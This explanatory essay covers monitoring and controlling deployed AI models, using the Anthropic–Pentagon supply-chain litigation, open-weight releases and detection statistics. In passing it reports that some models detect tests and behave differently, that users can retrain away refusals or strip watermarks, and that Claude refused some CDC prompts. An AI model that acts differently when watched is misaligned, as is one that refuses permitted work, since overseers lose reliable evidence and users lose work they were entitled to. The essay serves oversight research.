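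A stronger version of the government's argument is that the customer can't fully verify what the developer built. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before use by comparing its responses on realistic prompts with baselines and human answers. But a model that refuses one particular kind of order would pass every test that doesn't include such an order. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the appeals hearing in May. The developer also can't verify how the customer uses the model.

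This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose its suppliers carefully, but it applies to every company that trains large models. In August, the California judge found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage Claude. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also set aside the supply chain label that Hegseth had imposed under one law.

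The Washington appeals court upheld a second label, under a different law, by two votes to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, even if the motives are good. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates. In the California case, by contrast, Anthropic had shown that it can't update a deployed Claude like ordinary software, because an update means replacing the whole model after new tests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law required deception or subversion.

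On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed similar rulings before. Until the court decides otherwise, the second label stays in force and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contractors' defence work.

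If the ruling stands, it could also discourage developers from keeping any means of acting on what they observe. National Law Review warns that the government could treat an ordinary software company as a supply chain risk because it can push updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. A customer who fears interference may demand a product without those powers, but operators rely on them to repair a faulty model.

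### Models that anyone can download

A developer who releases a model's weights for download may receive no reports from the devices running it and have no way to intervene. Any telemetry comes from the software that runs the weights, and someone who doesn't want to send reports can load the weights into another program. A hosting site can count downloads, but not how widely the model is used. 10,000 downloads may come from 10,000 people who each tried the model once, or may include a company that copied it to a million devices.

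The developer can publish a corrected version, but that doesn't remove the old copies. Someone who downloaded the model to misuse it has a reason to keep the faulty one. Users can also retrain the model to weaken its refusals, so the developer's test results may no longer apply to the model they are running.

Outsiders sometimes find traces of such a model in published text. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's wording, could help them identify the model. But Rao and colleagues cite researchers who warn that hostile users can easily remove watermarks from text. A watermark also shows only where text came from, and it can't help outsiders detect misuse when nobody publishes the output.

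Organisations that run a downloaded model can still monitor it. A hospital that runs one on its own servers can log every exchange, compare a sample with expert judgments and switch the model off. It may be in a better position than a hospital that uses a hosted service and never learns when the model changes. But the hospital's monitoring protects only its own patients, and the developer can't count on every other user to monitor the model too.

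A developer can get some of the benefits of monitoring by offering the model through its own servers for a few months before releasing the weights. It can then fix faults that testing missed. But people who intend to misuse the model may wait for the weights, so a trial without incidents is weak evidence that the release will be safe.

### What monitoring does catch

The best reply to these objections is that many faults are common enough for even a weak monitor to catch. The monitor in the first calculation catches only 0.24% of bad events. If an update raises the rate of bad answers from one in 10,000 to one in 100, a fleet with 100,000 exchanges a day will produce 1,000 bad answers daily. The monitor then has a 91% chance of catching at least one on the first day and 99% within two days.

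The false alarms are manageable too, because the operator checks only 300 exchanges a day. A false alarm rate of 0.1% therefore produces about one false alarm every three days. After the update, the operator gets nearly three alerts a day, most of them real. The operator would almost certainly notice the change and could withdraw the update before most people noticed a problem.

Monitoring also works better when reporting is mandatory. Suppose a bank requires its laptops to report, and an employee misuses the assistant once on each of 200 working days. Even if the bank checks only 1% of exchanges and recognises 80% of the bad ones it checks, it has an 80% chance of catching at least one misuse. The employee could avoid this monitoring by using a personal phone.

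Monitoring provides evidence that laboratory tests can't, because it covers the inputs people actually supply. Rao and colleagues note that pre-release tests take place mainly in controlled settings, and that some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently. Evidence from monitoring is incomplete but still worth collecting. It makes sense to rely on monitoring mostly for frequent faults, and to use other measures for faults that would be disastrous the first time they occurred.

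### Measures that work without telemetry

Testing before release has a great advantage over monitoring because testers can choose the inputs. If one mushroom photo in 1,000 shows a death cap, an operator has to collect about three million photos from the field to get 3,000 of death caps, and experts then have to find them. A tester can simply assemble 3,000 labelled photos of death caps. If the app gets every one right, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one death cap in 1,000, provided that the photos resemble those that users take. Testers can also include blurred photos and unusual specimens, but they can't test a situation that nobody thought of.

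Limits built into the device can prevent harm even when the model is wrong and the device is offline. The mushroom app could have a fixed rule never to describe a mushroom as safe to eat. The weeding robot could stop and call the farmer once it has sprayed 5% of a field. The robot only has to measure the area it has sprayed, so the limit works even if the model can't tell a beet from a weed. The farmer would then lose 5% of the crop instead of all of it. In a very weedy field, though, the robot would keep stopping unnecessarily.

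Developers can also train limits into the model. Claude keeps the limits Anthropic trained into it when it runs on a classified network, even though no reports leave the network. These limits are less predictable than a fixed rule, because a model may refuse a harmless request or comply with a harmful one. The majority of the Washington appeals court also objected to them. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but thought that only its actions mattered.

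Staged updates limit how many people a new fault can harm. If the robot's maker had updated one machine on the first morning, the fault would have killed the crop in one field instead of 50. Staging works without telemetry in this case, since a farmer whose crop dies will certainly report it. It works less well for rare faults. If an operator sends an update to 1,000 phones first, a fault that affects one phone in 500 has an 86% chance of appearing among them, but a fault that affects one in 10,000 has only a 10% chance. The operator also has to wait long enough for people to notice a fault, and there may not be time for that with an urgent security fix.

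A local shut-off gives control to someone near the device. The farmer can press a red button on the robot, or a simple program can cut the power when the robot leaves its field. Neither needs a connection. Local control would also suit a customer like the Pentagon, which wants to be able to stop a model without letting its supplier stop it. But a person has to be watching, and stopping one robot doesn't stop the other 49.

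Incident reports can reveal severe harm after relatively few cases. If one mushroom poisoning in ten leads a doctor or relative to contact the app's maker, there is a 95% chance of at least one report after 29 poisonings. The weak monitor needs about 1,250 bad answers to reach the same chance of detection. Twenty-nine poisonings is still far too many before learning of a fault, and an operator could reduce that number by asking poison centres to report every case that involves an app.

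People report refusals much more readily than confident wrong answers, because a refusal is obvious to the person who receives it, while a wrong answer may go unnoticed for months. When the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025, the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government to resolve it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

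People who do notice a failure may not know where to report it. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops were unsure whether reports about a model's behaviour should go to the same place as reports about security flaws. Public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria, and one participant complained that the incidents people track depend heavily on news coverage. Minor failures, such as a weeding robot ruining a few rows of beets, probably won't make the news the way a poisoning might.
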